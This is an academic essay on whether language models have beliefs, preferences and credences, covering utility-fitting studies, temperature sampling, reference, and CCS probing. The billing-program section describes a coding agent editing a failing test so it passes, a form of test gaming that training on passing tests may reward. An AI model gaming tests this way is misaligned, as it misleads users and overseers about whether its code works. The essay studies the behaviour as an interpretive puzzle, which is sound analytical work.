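Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein remain cautious. An agent gets its goals from the user's prompt and normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour may also come from a patchwork of dispositions, produced by different stages of training and different instructions, rather than from a coherent set of desires.

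The borrowed goals are a smaller problem for working out what the agent believes. Many employees also pursue goals that someone else set, and if the prompt reveals the goal, the interpreter has one fewer unknown. The lack of memory restricts most ascriptions to a single session, but a long task provides plenty of evidence within that session. The possible patchwork is more serious, because the inference about the backup fails if the agent wants to save steps at one moment and not at the next.

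### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented evidence in *Utility Engineering* that language models do have coherent preferences. They described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. To allow for some inconsistency in the answers, they treated the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. To predict how often a model will prefer x to y, one subtracts y's mean from x's, divides by the square root of the sum of the variances, and uses the standard normal distribution to convert the result to a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the division gives 0.6, and the model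 should choose x about 73% of the time.

A model that chose at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models did so in fewer than 1% of sets. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

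One of the tests involves belief as well as desire. Mazeika and colleagues took an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, and compared a model's utility for it with the average of its utilities for the possible winners, weighted by how likely each was. The two figures were closer in larger models. If they matched exactly, an interpreter could use the model's utilities to infer its credences. Suppose there are only two possible Democratic winners, with utilities of 2 and 4, and the model gives a Democratic win a utility of 3.5. Its credence that the second candidate would win, given a Democratic win, would then be 0.75, since 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5. This would measure a credence without any payment. But other combinations of credences and utilities could fit the same preferences, as they did for Karl and the trader, and the inferred credence is only as reliable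 as the utilities.

Two later studies suggest that the utilities aren't very reliable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, arranged seven versions of each from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. When models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But when the alternative was a different outcome, they often chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average across 16 model configurations, models chose each version at least as often as any worse version in only 59.5% of cases. Claude Opus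 4.6 did best, with 80.1%, when it could reason before answering. Larger models weren't consistently better, and the mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the largest.

This test is strict because each proportion came from 20 trials, and a single different answer could break the order. Curves that moved in only one direction accounted for about 93% of the variation on average, so the models mostly responded to improvements in a regular way. The results give little reason to doubt that models rank very good outcomes above very bad ones, but they are evidence against trusting small differences in utility.

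Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money was worth a life, changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest.

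The election calculation depends on exact utilities. If the utility of a Democratic win fell from 3.5 to 3 because the user wanted a Reddit post, while the candidates' utilities stayed the same, the inferred credence would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the model had learned nothing about the candidates.

Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or only its estimate of what the user expects. Similarly, a pupil may write an essay defending a view she doesn't hold. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to this kind of instability. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the variation might come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If the goal is to please the user, a model's answers about its preferences may mainly reflect its predictions of what users will like.

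### Whether the preferences guide action

These studies asked models to choose between descriptions, and the choices had no consequences. People's hypothetical choices also differ from the ones they make when something is at stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore required 20 models to do the tasks they chose. A model might choose whether to convert 10 or 20 numbers to Roman numerals, or whether to invent 10 or 20 joke acronyms. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when the amount of text was the same. The difference was larger in more capable models.

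More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices of which questions to answer. For professional tasks, the evidence for this trend was weak once Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position.

Choosing a task is different from working for a reward. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The judges were other language models that didn't know what was at stake. Excluding ties, they preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome to the one written for a low-ranked outcome in 51.2%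 of comparisons, about what chance would produce. The models were capable of better work, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

This result supports Herrmann and Levinstein's suspicion that models may not care about payment, but it may instead be that the models didn't believe the sponsor was real. Someone who cares about a cause won't write a better essay for it if she thinks the offer is fictitious. The supposed consequences did have some effect. When success would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which Zhou and Ackerman named no sponsor or cause. But training against harmful requests could have this effect whether or not a model believed the offer.

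### One action with two explanations

Stalnaker, in a passage quoted by Goldstein and Levinstein, defines belief and desire together. On his account, someone desires a thing if she is inclined to do what would achieve it if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is inclined to do what would satisfy her desires if this belief and her others were true. An action therefore reveals a belief only in combination with a desire. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of two models, one that aims to deceive and one that aims to tell the truth. True beliefs help both equally, but the two will behave quite differently.

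Suppose Priya maintains a billing program. An automated test checks that the program charges a late fee on day 30, but the program charges it on day 31. Priya changes the test to check for day 31, and it now passes. She may be a careful programmer who thinks the test was wrong, or a hasty one who thinks the program is wrong but wants the test to pass with as little work as possible.

| Explanation | Credence that the test was wrong | What she values | Expected utility of changing the test | Expected utility of changing the program |
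|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | Correct bills: 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hasty | 0.1 | A passing test: 1, minus 0.1 for editing the test or 0.3 for editing the program | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Changing the test is the better option on both explanations. The same two explanations would fit a coding agent that made the same change, and the hasty one wouldn't be far-fetched, since developers often reward such agents in training for passing tests. On that explanation, the agent's credence about the test doesn't affect the expected utilities, so the change would be no evidence of what the agent believes.

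Priya's further choices could distinguish between the explanations. Someone could show her the customer's contract, which says the fee is due on day 30. If she is careful, she will restore the test and repair the program, but if she is hasty, she will change nothing, because the test already passes.

This would reveal what she wants but not what she believed before she saw the contract. To find that out, someone could tell her, before showing her the contract, that a second set of tests based on it will run overnight. Like a bet with a passing test as the prize, the announcement gives even a hasty programmer a reason to get the program right. She will repair the program if she thinks it is wrong, and leave it alone if she thinks the original test is wrong.

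An experimenter could give a coding agent the same choices, restarting it from the same point to try each change separately, as often as necessary. This is an advantage over testing Priya, who will remember the contract once she has seen it.

However, the comparison assumes that the agent's desires stay the same, and the announcement might change them as well as inform the agent. Mentioning tests might make an agent care more about passing them, just as asking for a Reddit post changed models' exchange rates. The experimenter would have to vary the wording to rule this out. The agent might also realize it is in an experiment, a possibility Wang and colleagues raise about their own results. Priya might behave differently too if she knew her employer was watching.

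### Where models still differ from people

The trade-off between belief and desire arises for people as well as models. Karl's meal of mushrooms could be explained in two ways, and Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem showed that framing affects human choices too. But Karl's interpreter could dismiss one explanation because people rarely want to be ill, whereas nobody has an equally reliable list of what language models normally want.

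Research can supply such a list, and these studies have begun to do so. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had utilities more similar to one another. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers and found that they largely preferred the same kinds of question, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. Agreement was weaker for professional tasks, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. If regularities like these persist in new models, they could fill the role that Lewis gave to common knowledge of what people want.

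So the difference between models and people is one of degree, and it is shrinking, though faster for some beliefs than for others. When an agent works towards a clear goal over many steps, its behaviour often gives an interpreter good grounds for ascribing practical beliefs to it, such as that a file exists or that a program is faulty. It is harder to find out what a model believes about matters that don't affect its tasks, such as the causes of a distant war. An experimenter could offer a person a bet on the answer. To do the same with a model, the experimenter would need a prize that the model demonstrably works for, and models did not demonstrably work for the outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman offered.

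## Speech, training and contact with the world

What a model writes is the most plentiful evidence of its beliefs on subjects that make no difference to its tasks, such as the causes of a distant war. People also learn most of one another's opinions from speech. Lewis thought this works because speakers maintain a convention of truthfulness, so their sentences normally express what they believe unless they have a special reason to deceive. Whether an interpreter can treat a model's sentences the same way depends on how its developers trained it.

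### Truthfulness after training

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue text. A model that has had only this stage will probably continue the opening of an encyclopedia article on bats with something true about their eyes. If the text is a ghost story told by a superstitious gravedigger, the model will add what the gravedigger would say about bats, and if it is a weak pupil's exam paper, the model may add another mistake. Karl avoids saying "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present, but this model doesn't avoid a sentence for being false, and what it writes is evidence about who would have written such a text.

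Training on human ratings makes a model more truthful only where raters can recognize a false answer. A model trained this way may tell the truth about the capital of France but give a merely plausible answer about a rare disease. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that when a model's answers vary between conversations, it may be saying things it does not believe, in which case the variation is evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. But if models often did this, an interpreter could learn little about their beliefs from their answers.

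Under Lewis's convention, hearers also normally believe what speakers tell them, and models meet this condition fairly well. If a user tells a coding agent that the main server is down, the agent will normally stop sending requests to that server.

An interpreter can also compare what an agent writes with what it does. If an agent reports that a program works but keeps repairing it, the report probably doesn't express its belief. If its reports and actions agree over many tasks, the interpreter has some reason to trust its reports on similar subjects, but much less reason to trust what it writes about a distant war.

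### Whose beliefs are in question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a medieval physician and then asks what causes fevers, and it answers that they come from too much yellow bile. This doesn't show that the model believes in the four humours. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues recommended describing everything a chatbot says as role play, including what it says as a helpful assistant. An interpreter might then be asking about the beliefs of the network, of the assistant character that developers trained it to play, or of whatever takes part in a particular conversation.

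Asking the chatbot to stop acting doesn't establish that its reply is sincere. In "Communication and Convention" (1984), Davidson imagined an actor in a scene about a fire who notices that the theatre really is burning. He shouts "Fire!" and adds that he means it, but the audience can take this as part of the play. Davidson concluded that no form of words could guarantee sincerity, because actors and liars would immediately use it too. Similarly, a chatbot told to say what it really thinks may be playing another role, that of a chatbot that has stopped acting.

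The audience would learn more by seeing the actor run for the exit. A user could try something similar with a chatbot playing a physician by telling it that she has just swallowed a bottle of painkillers. If the chatbot drops the archaic language and tells her to call an ambulance, the physician's beliefs weren't the only ones affecting its answers. A belief that affects the output in every role is a better candidate for the assistant's own belief than one that disappears when the role ends. The assistant may still be a role, but it has more in common with a person doing a job than with a part in a play, because it is the default role, it limits what the others can do, and in an agent it chooses the actions.

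The network itself is a less obvious believer, because its weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that someone has a belief only if she ought to give it up when she meets strong evidence against it, and that she ought to give it up only if she can. Fixed weights can't change in response to evidence, but a model can change its answers within a conversation, for instance by planning a new route when told that a bridge has closed. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore distinguish what the weights store from what the activations represent at a given moment, and suggest that the activations could meet Helton's condition even if the weights don't.

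An interpreter who doesn't specify whose beliefs are being described may find contradictions that aren't there. Suppose a user falsely tells a model that a bridge has closed. The model plans around the closure in that conversation but sends someone across the bridge in another. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, but neither holds contradictory beliefs. This problem rarely arises with people, because a person keeps their memories from one setting to the next, as an actor does after a play.

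### Three measures of confidence

Researchers often want to know how confident a model is, as well as which answer it prefers. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine three ways of measuring that confidence. They argue that researchers who use these methods mean it literally when they say a model has a credence. They find it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they doubt that the methods would measure them correctly.

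The simplest way to find out what a language model believes is to ask it. If it outputs "I am 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*," the researcher records a credence of 0.75. But the program picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the next run might produce 90%. The model also learned to write about confidence from people describing theirs, and may be repeating what such people typically say. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80% are true. Calibration doesn't remove the doubt, because a model could achieve it by imitating a calibrated person.

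Another method is to ask the model 100 times who directed the film and count the answers. If it names Fincher 95 times, the researcher infers a credence of about 0.95 in Fincher. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the researcher infers a credence of 0.4 in Fincher.

These counts depend on a setting called temperature, which the user can choose. The network gives every possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token k has score $x_k$ and the temperature is T, its probability is

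$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose the question is whether Fincher directed the film, and the only possible answers are "Yes", with a score of 2, and "No", with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Yes" is e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Other temperatures give different results:

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
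| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The network and its scores are the same in every row, so the model's credence presumably is too. Users can also tell the software to ignore unlikely tokens. If it draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds 0.85, at a temperature of 1 that set contains only "Yes", so the model will say "Yes" 100 times out of 100.

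Keeling and Street think a researcher can avoid these distortions by sampling from all the tokens at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. But they point out that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should then match a credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will say "Yes" every time, not 70 times out of 100.

The first stage of training gives the probabilities a meaning. Its usual scoring rule is strictly proper, like the Brier rule, so a model scores best on average by giving each token its true chance of coming next. At a temperature of 1, a probability of 0.88 for "Yes" is then something like a credence that the next word is "Yes". This is a credence about what people write, which can differ from the credence the researcher wants, about who directed the film. Training on ratings changes the probabilities again, and its aim is not to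 improve them as estimates of what people write.

The third method reads the probabilities directly and needs a rule for turning them into a credence. Suppose that after the question about Fincher, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other words for yes 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.20, and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give these results:

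| Rule | Credence that Fincher directed the film |
|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Add the other words for yes | 0.60 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 |

Measuring the model's credence by the probability of "Yes" alone ignores other ways of agreeing. If we add the probabilities of synonyms, irrelevant words still lower the credence. Dividing by the total probability of all yes and no answers removes the irrelevant words, but it also removes "Probably", which does express an opinion on the question. No obvious formula combines a 20% chance of saying "Probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may also change all the probabilities.

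Several of these doubts also apply to people. Keeling and Street accept that someone with a particular credence may report various figures close to it. People's answers also depend on wording, and nobody has an exact rule for converting "probably" into a number. Temperature has no close human counterpart. Tiredness or a time limit can make someone's answers more erratic, but interpreters know roughly which conditions are normal for people. Researchers can manage this difference by setting the temperature and reporting it.

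The worry about imitation is more serious for models. A child also learns the phrase "I'm fairly sure" from others, but her confidence affects her behaviour before she has words for it, as when she hesitates at the edge of a frozen pond. A researcher can look for a similar connection between confidence and behaviour in an agent. Suppose an agent needs to know whether someone has backed up the images, and it is worth checking only if its credence that they have is 0.9 or lower. If the agent reports a credence of 0.95 but checks anyway, its report doesn't match the credence that guides its actions.

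### The argument from training

Some critics extend the point about imitation to everything a model writes. They argue that training fully explains the model's output, so there is no reason to suppose that the model believes anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply, as they do to the point about matrix multiplication, that explaining the output by training needn't compete with explaining it by beliefs.

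A model could predict the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by remembering the sentence or by drawing the inference, and either would reduce its error in training. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training in token prediction that it does nothing else. Anyone who reasons this way mistakes the training goal for a full description of what the model does and overlooks the later stages of training.

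The same reasoning about people would be plainly wrong. Natural selection favoured brains whose owners left more descendants, but it doesn't follow that people have no beliefs about the weather or that they talk about it only to reproduce. Such beliefs helped their ancestors survive. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could likewise help a model predict words, for instance in a physics textbook. They note that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts weights in the direction that reduces error, but they don't think this difference affects whether the resulting states can represent anything.

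An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe, shows that a network's training goal can reveal little about its mechanism. Nanda's team trained a small network on addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorized the answers in its training data, so it got all of those sums right but did badly on new ones. Much later in training, with the goal unchanged, it learned a general method, did well on new sums and lost the memorized answers. Inspecting a network doesn't always reveal a general method, however. Some researchers think the Othello network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few simple principles.

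Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that explanations from training are often uninformative, because they fit almost any output after the fact but predict little in advance. They accept that training can sometimes explain a behaviour without attributing a mental state to the model. Models are trained on many descriptions of conscious experience, so they would produce similar descriptions whether or not they were conscious. Training could likewise explain why a model outputs "I believe that bats can see" without having that belief. This kind of explanation is much less plausible when an agent designs suitable lighting for a bat enclosure and nobody has mentioned that bats can see.

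A more ambitious version of the argument is that models have the wrong history to mean or understand anything. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model produces text without communicative intent or any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write and win their approval. Research on the trained model is needed to find out whether it has done so.

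The comparison with evolution supports only the claim that models could have beliefs, because evolution and text prediction reward different things. An animal that misjudges where a cliff is may fall off it, even if every other animal makes the same mistake. A model learning to predict text does worse if it expects the truth where people usually write a falsehood, which makes popular opinion a plausible rival feature to truth.

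Later training may change this. Millière and Buckner report an argument that training on human preferences can give internal states the function of representing the world, by selecting those that lead to factually accurate answers. But Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters may also reward false answers they believe. A model's training history is therefore better evidence about which states it is likely to have than about whether it has beliefs at all.

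### Davidson's triangulation

Training on text also raises the question of how a model's states could be about anything except text. Davidson faced a similar question about people. When Tala says "Oru", the rain is one cause, but so are the light that reaches her eyes and the signals in her optic nerves. All of these occur each time she says it, so something must determine that her belief is about rain rather than light or nerves.

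Davidson's answer, which he first sketched in "Rational Animals" (1982), requires a second creature. The interpreter also responds to the rain, and he notices that Tala responds when he does. The causes of their responses pass through different eyes, but both chains lead back to the rain. Davidson compared this to triangulation, in which surveyors locate a distant object by taking its direction from two places. On his view, a simple belief is about the cause that the two creatures share.

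A second creature also makes it possible to count a response as a mistake. When the sprinkler hit her window, Tala responded as she does to rain, while a neighbour outside under the clear sky did not. From Tala's responses alone, we could equally well say that she was wrong about rain or right about water on windows. Davidson thought the two creatures must also communicate, so that each can recognize that the other is responding to the same thing.

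Davidson applied similar ideas to machines in "Turing's Test" (1990). Alan Turing had proposed that an interrogator question a machine by exchanging typed messages. Davidson objected that the interrogator sees too little, because she can't observe how the machine's words are connected with objects, not because she can't look inside it.

Text connects a model with objects indirectly. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, cats cause people to write about cats, and what people write causes the model's activations. Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that this isn't enough. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, but has never seen anything on land. If one islander invents a catapult and describes it, they said, the octopus can't know what a catapult is. Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure about the case, but they reply that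 a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Davidson could still object that the octopus and the islander never respond to a catapult together, so neither can correct the other about it.

Recent systems come closer to meeting Davidson's requirement. A programmer and a coding agent can read the same error message and disagree about its cause. The agent may attribute the error to the database and the programmer to a faulty date. A test that both can see may then show which was right. Models that accept images can also discuss a photograph with a user. So if triangulation is necessary for belief, the best candidates for a model's beliefs are those about the files, programs and pictures it shares with people.

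Triangulation may not be necessary for belief, however. On Davidson's account, someone who grew up alone on an island would have no beliefs about the fruit he picks every day. Anyone who finds this absurd can deny that beliefs depend on triangulation and still accept that it helps interpreters find out what beliefs are about.

### A life history of reading

Lewis didn't require interaction with a second creature for having beliefs. To apply his principle of charity to a language model, an interpreter has to decide what counts as the model's evidence, and then ask whether an inductive method like ours would lead from that evidence to the beliefs attributed to the model.

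It is more natural to treat the training text as something the model has read than as something that only sets its starting point. The model's confidence that Paris is the capital of France is then what one would expect of a well-read person. The comparison between training and evolution suggests the second view, on which the model's evidence is whatever appears in the conversation. But the model would then start every conversation almost certain about Paris without any evidence, and charity counts against ascribing unsupported certainty, as it did in the case of the mushrooms.

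A good reader considers how reliable sources are and whether they are independent. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 that bats can see. It then reads two zoology books that say they can and 20 casual remarks that they are blind. A zoology book is right 95% of the time, so each book multiplies the odds that bats can see by 0.95/0.05 = 19. A casual remark is right 60% of the time, so each one divides the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the remarks are independent, the odds are 19² / 1.5²⁰, or about 0.11, and the credence is about 0.10. But if all 20 people are repeating the same proverb, their remarks should count only once. The odds are then 19² / 1.5, or about 241, and the credence is over 0.99.

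An interpreter who thinks a human reader would recognize the proverb should therefore expect a model that shares our inductive method to believe that bats can see. A model that only counted sentences would conclude that bats are blind. The prediction depends on whether the model treats the text as evidence about the world and considers why people wrote it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that networks can infer facts about the processes that generate the sequences they see. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers, the kind of network that most language models use, on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks never saw the states of those processes, but the geometry of their activations matched the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states after seeing the same sequence. This is the kind of inference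 that Lewis's principle calls for, although the hidden processes were far simpler than the world that produced the internet.

The comparison with human readers is weakest where understanding a text depends on other experience. People understand a description of a sour taste partly because they have tasted sour things. The interpreter could easily imagine having seen three people eat Karl's mushrooms, but not having learned everything from text. Testimony can support beliefs about what a person has never perceived. Someone blind from birth, for example, can learn from others that ripe tomatoes are red. But that person can still touch and taste tomatoes. A text-only model has no such contact with the world, though models that process images have some.

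### Whether a model's words refer

A subject's words can help an interpreter find its beliefs only if the words mean something when the subject uses them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no such meaning, because what a word means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and models have no suitable intentions.

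In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention determines which kind of bat she meant. The intention needn't be a conscious thought, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

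They give several reasons for thinking that a model can't have even such implicit intentions. One is that it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers, whatever the word means. That is true only of the list the model starts with. By the later layers, "bat" can have different activations after a sentence about caves than after one about baseball. They also repeat the argument from training, that it teaches a model only about correlations between tokens.

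Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally left in the shape of an English sentence. The trail has no meaning of its own, but a passer-by can interpret it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the meaning assigned in this way "ersatz meaning" and use it to explain how people can learn from models. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, users assume that "bats" refers to the animals because that makes the answer relevant and probably true.

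Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models' words may well refer to things. They imagined Luke, who repeats the only sentence he has read about Peano, which wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke has never met Peano and knows nothing true about him, but what he says is false because it is about Peano, and Gödel proved the result. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because its history leads back through other speakers to Peano himself. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so a model's use of "Peano" could refer to him too.

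Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this view, thought that reference depends on the speaker's intention as well as the name's history. Someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he learned it from. If he hears of Napoleon and decides to give the name to his pet aardvark, he no longer uses it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, and they see no clear argument that a model can't have it. Other philosophers don't require this intention. Millière and Buckner describe one proposal in which a model's design replaces the intention by making the model continue existing patterns of use, and another in which mechanical repetition is enough.

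In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that history alone can't determine reference. "Water" refers to H₂O, which has been present throughout the word's history. But oxygen was present wherever H₂O was, so that history doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Quine's linguist had the same problem in deciding whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, since the two are always present together.

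The objection that history alone doesn't determine what a word means applies to people as much as to models. For people, part of the answer is that they use the two words differently, saying that water is good to drink and that fires need oxygen. Models also use the words differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that patterns of use don't determine meaning either, because the pattern that governs "and" also fits an electrical circuit that is on only when two switches are on. But history and use can each rule out interpretations that the other leaves open, since the history of "water" has nothing to do with switches and the way the word is used doesn't fit oxygen.

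Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models aren't sensitive to meaning. If the sentences in the training text had meant wildly different things to the people who wrote them, but every statistical pattern in the text had stayed the same, the model would have ended up with the same weights. Something similar is true of people. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people there could have been in the same relevant brain states as people on Earth, though their word "water" referred to something else. If that doesn't deprive our words of meaning, getting the same weights doesn't deprive a model's words of meaning either.

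Even a complete theory of reference wouldn't settle whether models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French aloud without understanding it still has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them. A photocopy of a book, meanwhile, is meaningful although the copier believes nothing. A critic who adopts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument has to show that models lack intentions before concluding that their words are meaningless, so that conclusion isn't independent evidence that models lack beliefs. And if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, an interpreter who reads a model's sentence about Peano knows whom it is about, but still has to find out whether the model believes it.

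## One internal feature or the whole agent

When Karl's neighbours conclude that he believes his sister exists, they also assume that he wants her to have his news, remembers where she lives and knows what a postbox is for. If they changed their minds about one of these, they might have to change the others, because all the ascriptions together have to fit what he has seen and done. A researcher who uses Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) works on a much smaller problem, looking for one way of combining activations that gives coherent outputs on the sentences she has chosen. In this search, she doesn't consider what the model wants, what evidence it has had or what it does next.

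The interpreter and the researcher also reason in opposite directions. The interpreter assumes that Tala's beliefs are largely coherent and uses this to rule out some ascriptions, whereas the researcher finds something coherent and infers that it is belief. The researcher's inference is unreliable because something can be coherent without being belief.

### A decoder trained on brain scans

The closest human counterpart to a CCS probe is a decoder trained on brain scans. Suppose Nadia hears 500 statements and their negations while a scanner records 4,000 measurements for each of the 1,000 sentences. A researcher who never asks her anything or sees her act uses the CCS loss to train a decoder on the recordings until its outputs are coherent. The decoder outputs 0.98 for "Bats can see".

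Few people would take this as good evidence that Nadia believes bats can see. The decoder might be responding to the word "not", to whether a sentence surprises her, or to whether she has heard it before. With 4,000 weights and only 1,000 recordings, it could match almost any list of verdicts, including one the researcher made by tossing a coin for each pair. Testing the decoder on new statements would show if it had been fitted to coin tosses, because its outputs would no longer be coherent. But the test wouldn't detect a decoder that was tracking surprise, since a statement and its negation are rarely both surprising.

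Someone can distrust this decoder without doubting that Nadia has beliefs or that her friends know many of them. So a critic of CCS can hold people and models to the same standard. To make the decoder credible, the researcher would have to compare its outputs with what Nadia says and does.

### What a search for coherence finds

CCS could still work in practice if belief were the only coherent feature in a model's activations, or the easiest one to find. Farquhar and colleagues give reasons to doubt both. The proof of their first theorem is very short. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that outputs h for the version ending in "Yes" and 1 − h for the version ending in "No". Its loss on every question is

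$$[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

The first term is zero because h − h = 0, and the second because either h or 1 − h is always 0.

A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be altered to give any list of verdicts without changing its loss. This is done by replacing each output on the right set of questions with 1 minus that output, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8.

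As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the theorems show that such probes exist, not that training will find them. For instance, a simple probe may be unable to extract the number of letters from the activations. A probe largely picks up whichever feature is most prominent, so they planted some features to see what it would find.

They had models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and trained each kind of probe 50 times from different random starting weights. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classified the reviews well without these words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

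The second experiment is closer to the worry about popular opinion. Each prompt described Alice, an expert with whom everyone agrees, and said whether she judged the review positive or negative, with her verdict chosen at random. The CCS probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately but not whether the review was actually positive. In the third experiment, the task was to identify the subject of a text, and the prompt didn't include Alice's answer for that text. It showed her answering earlier examples correctly except when the subject was a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. They did fairly well on other texts.

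Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers. CCS missed them because something else in the activations stood out more. Nadia's decoder might well make the same mistake. If she heard Alice's verdict before every review, it would be on her mind, and the decoder could pick up that verdict even if she had formed her own opinion of the film.

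Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes in their second experiment may not have tracked Alice's opinion itself. Each prompt ended with the word "positive" or "negative", and a probe could have succeeded by checking whether that word matched the one in Alice's verdict. With a model trained to follow instructions, they got an equally clear result only when Alice repeated herself several times.

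Another of their results suggests that coherence contributes little even when CCS works. They compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use coherence. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. The success of CCS may therefore come mostly from writing each question with both answers, which makes the difference between true and false stand out.

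A probe can pick up a misleading feature that nobody planted. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on the eighth-last layer of LLaMA 30b, the probe no longer separated sentences neatly by whether they contained "not". It still reached a low loss of 0.013, so it had found some coherent feature, but it was right 50.2% of the time and nobody knows what the feature is.

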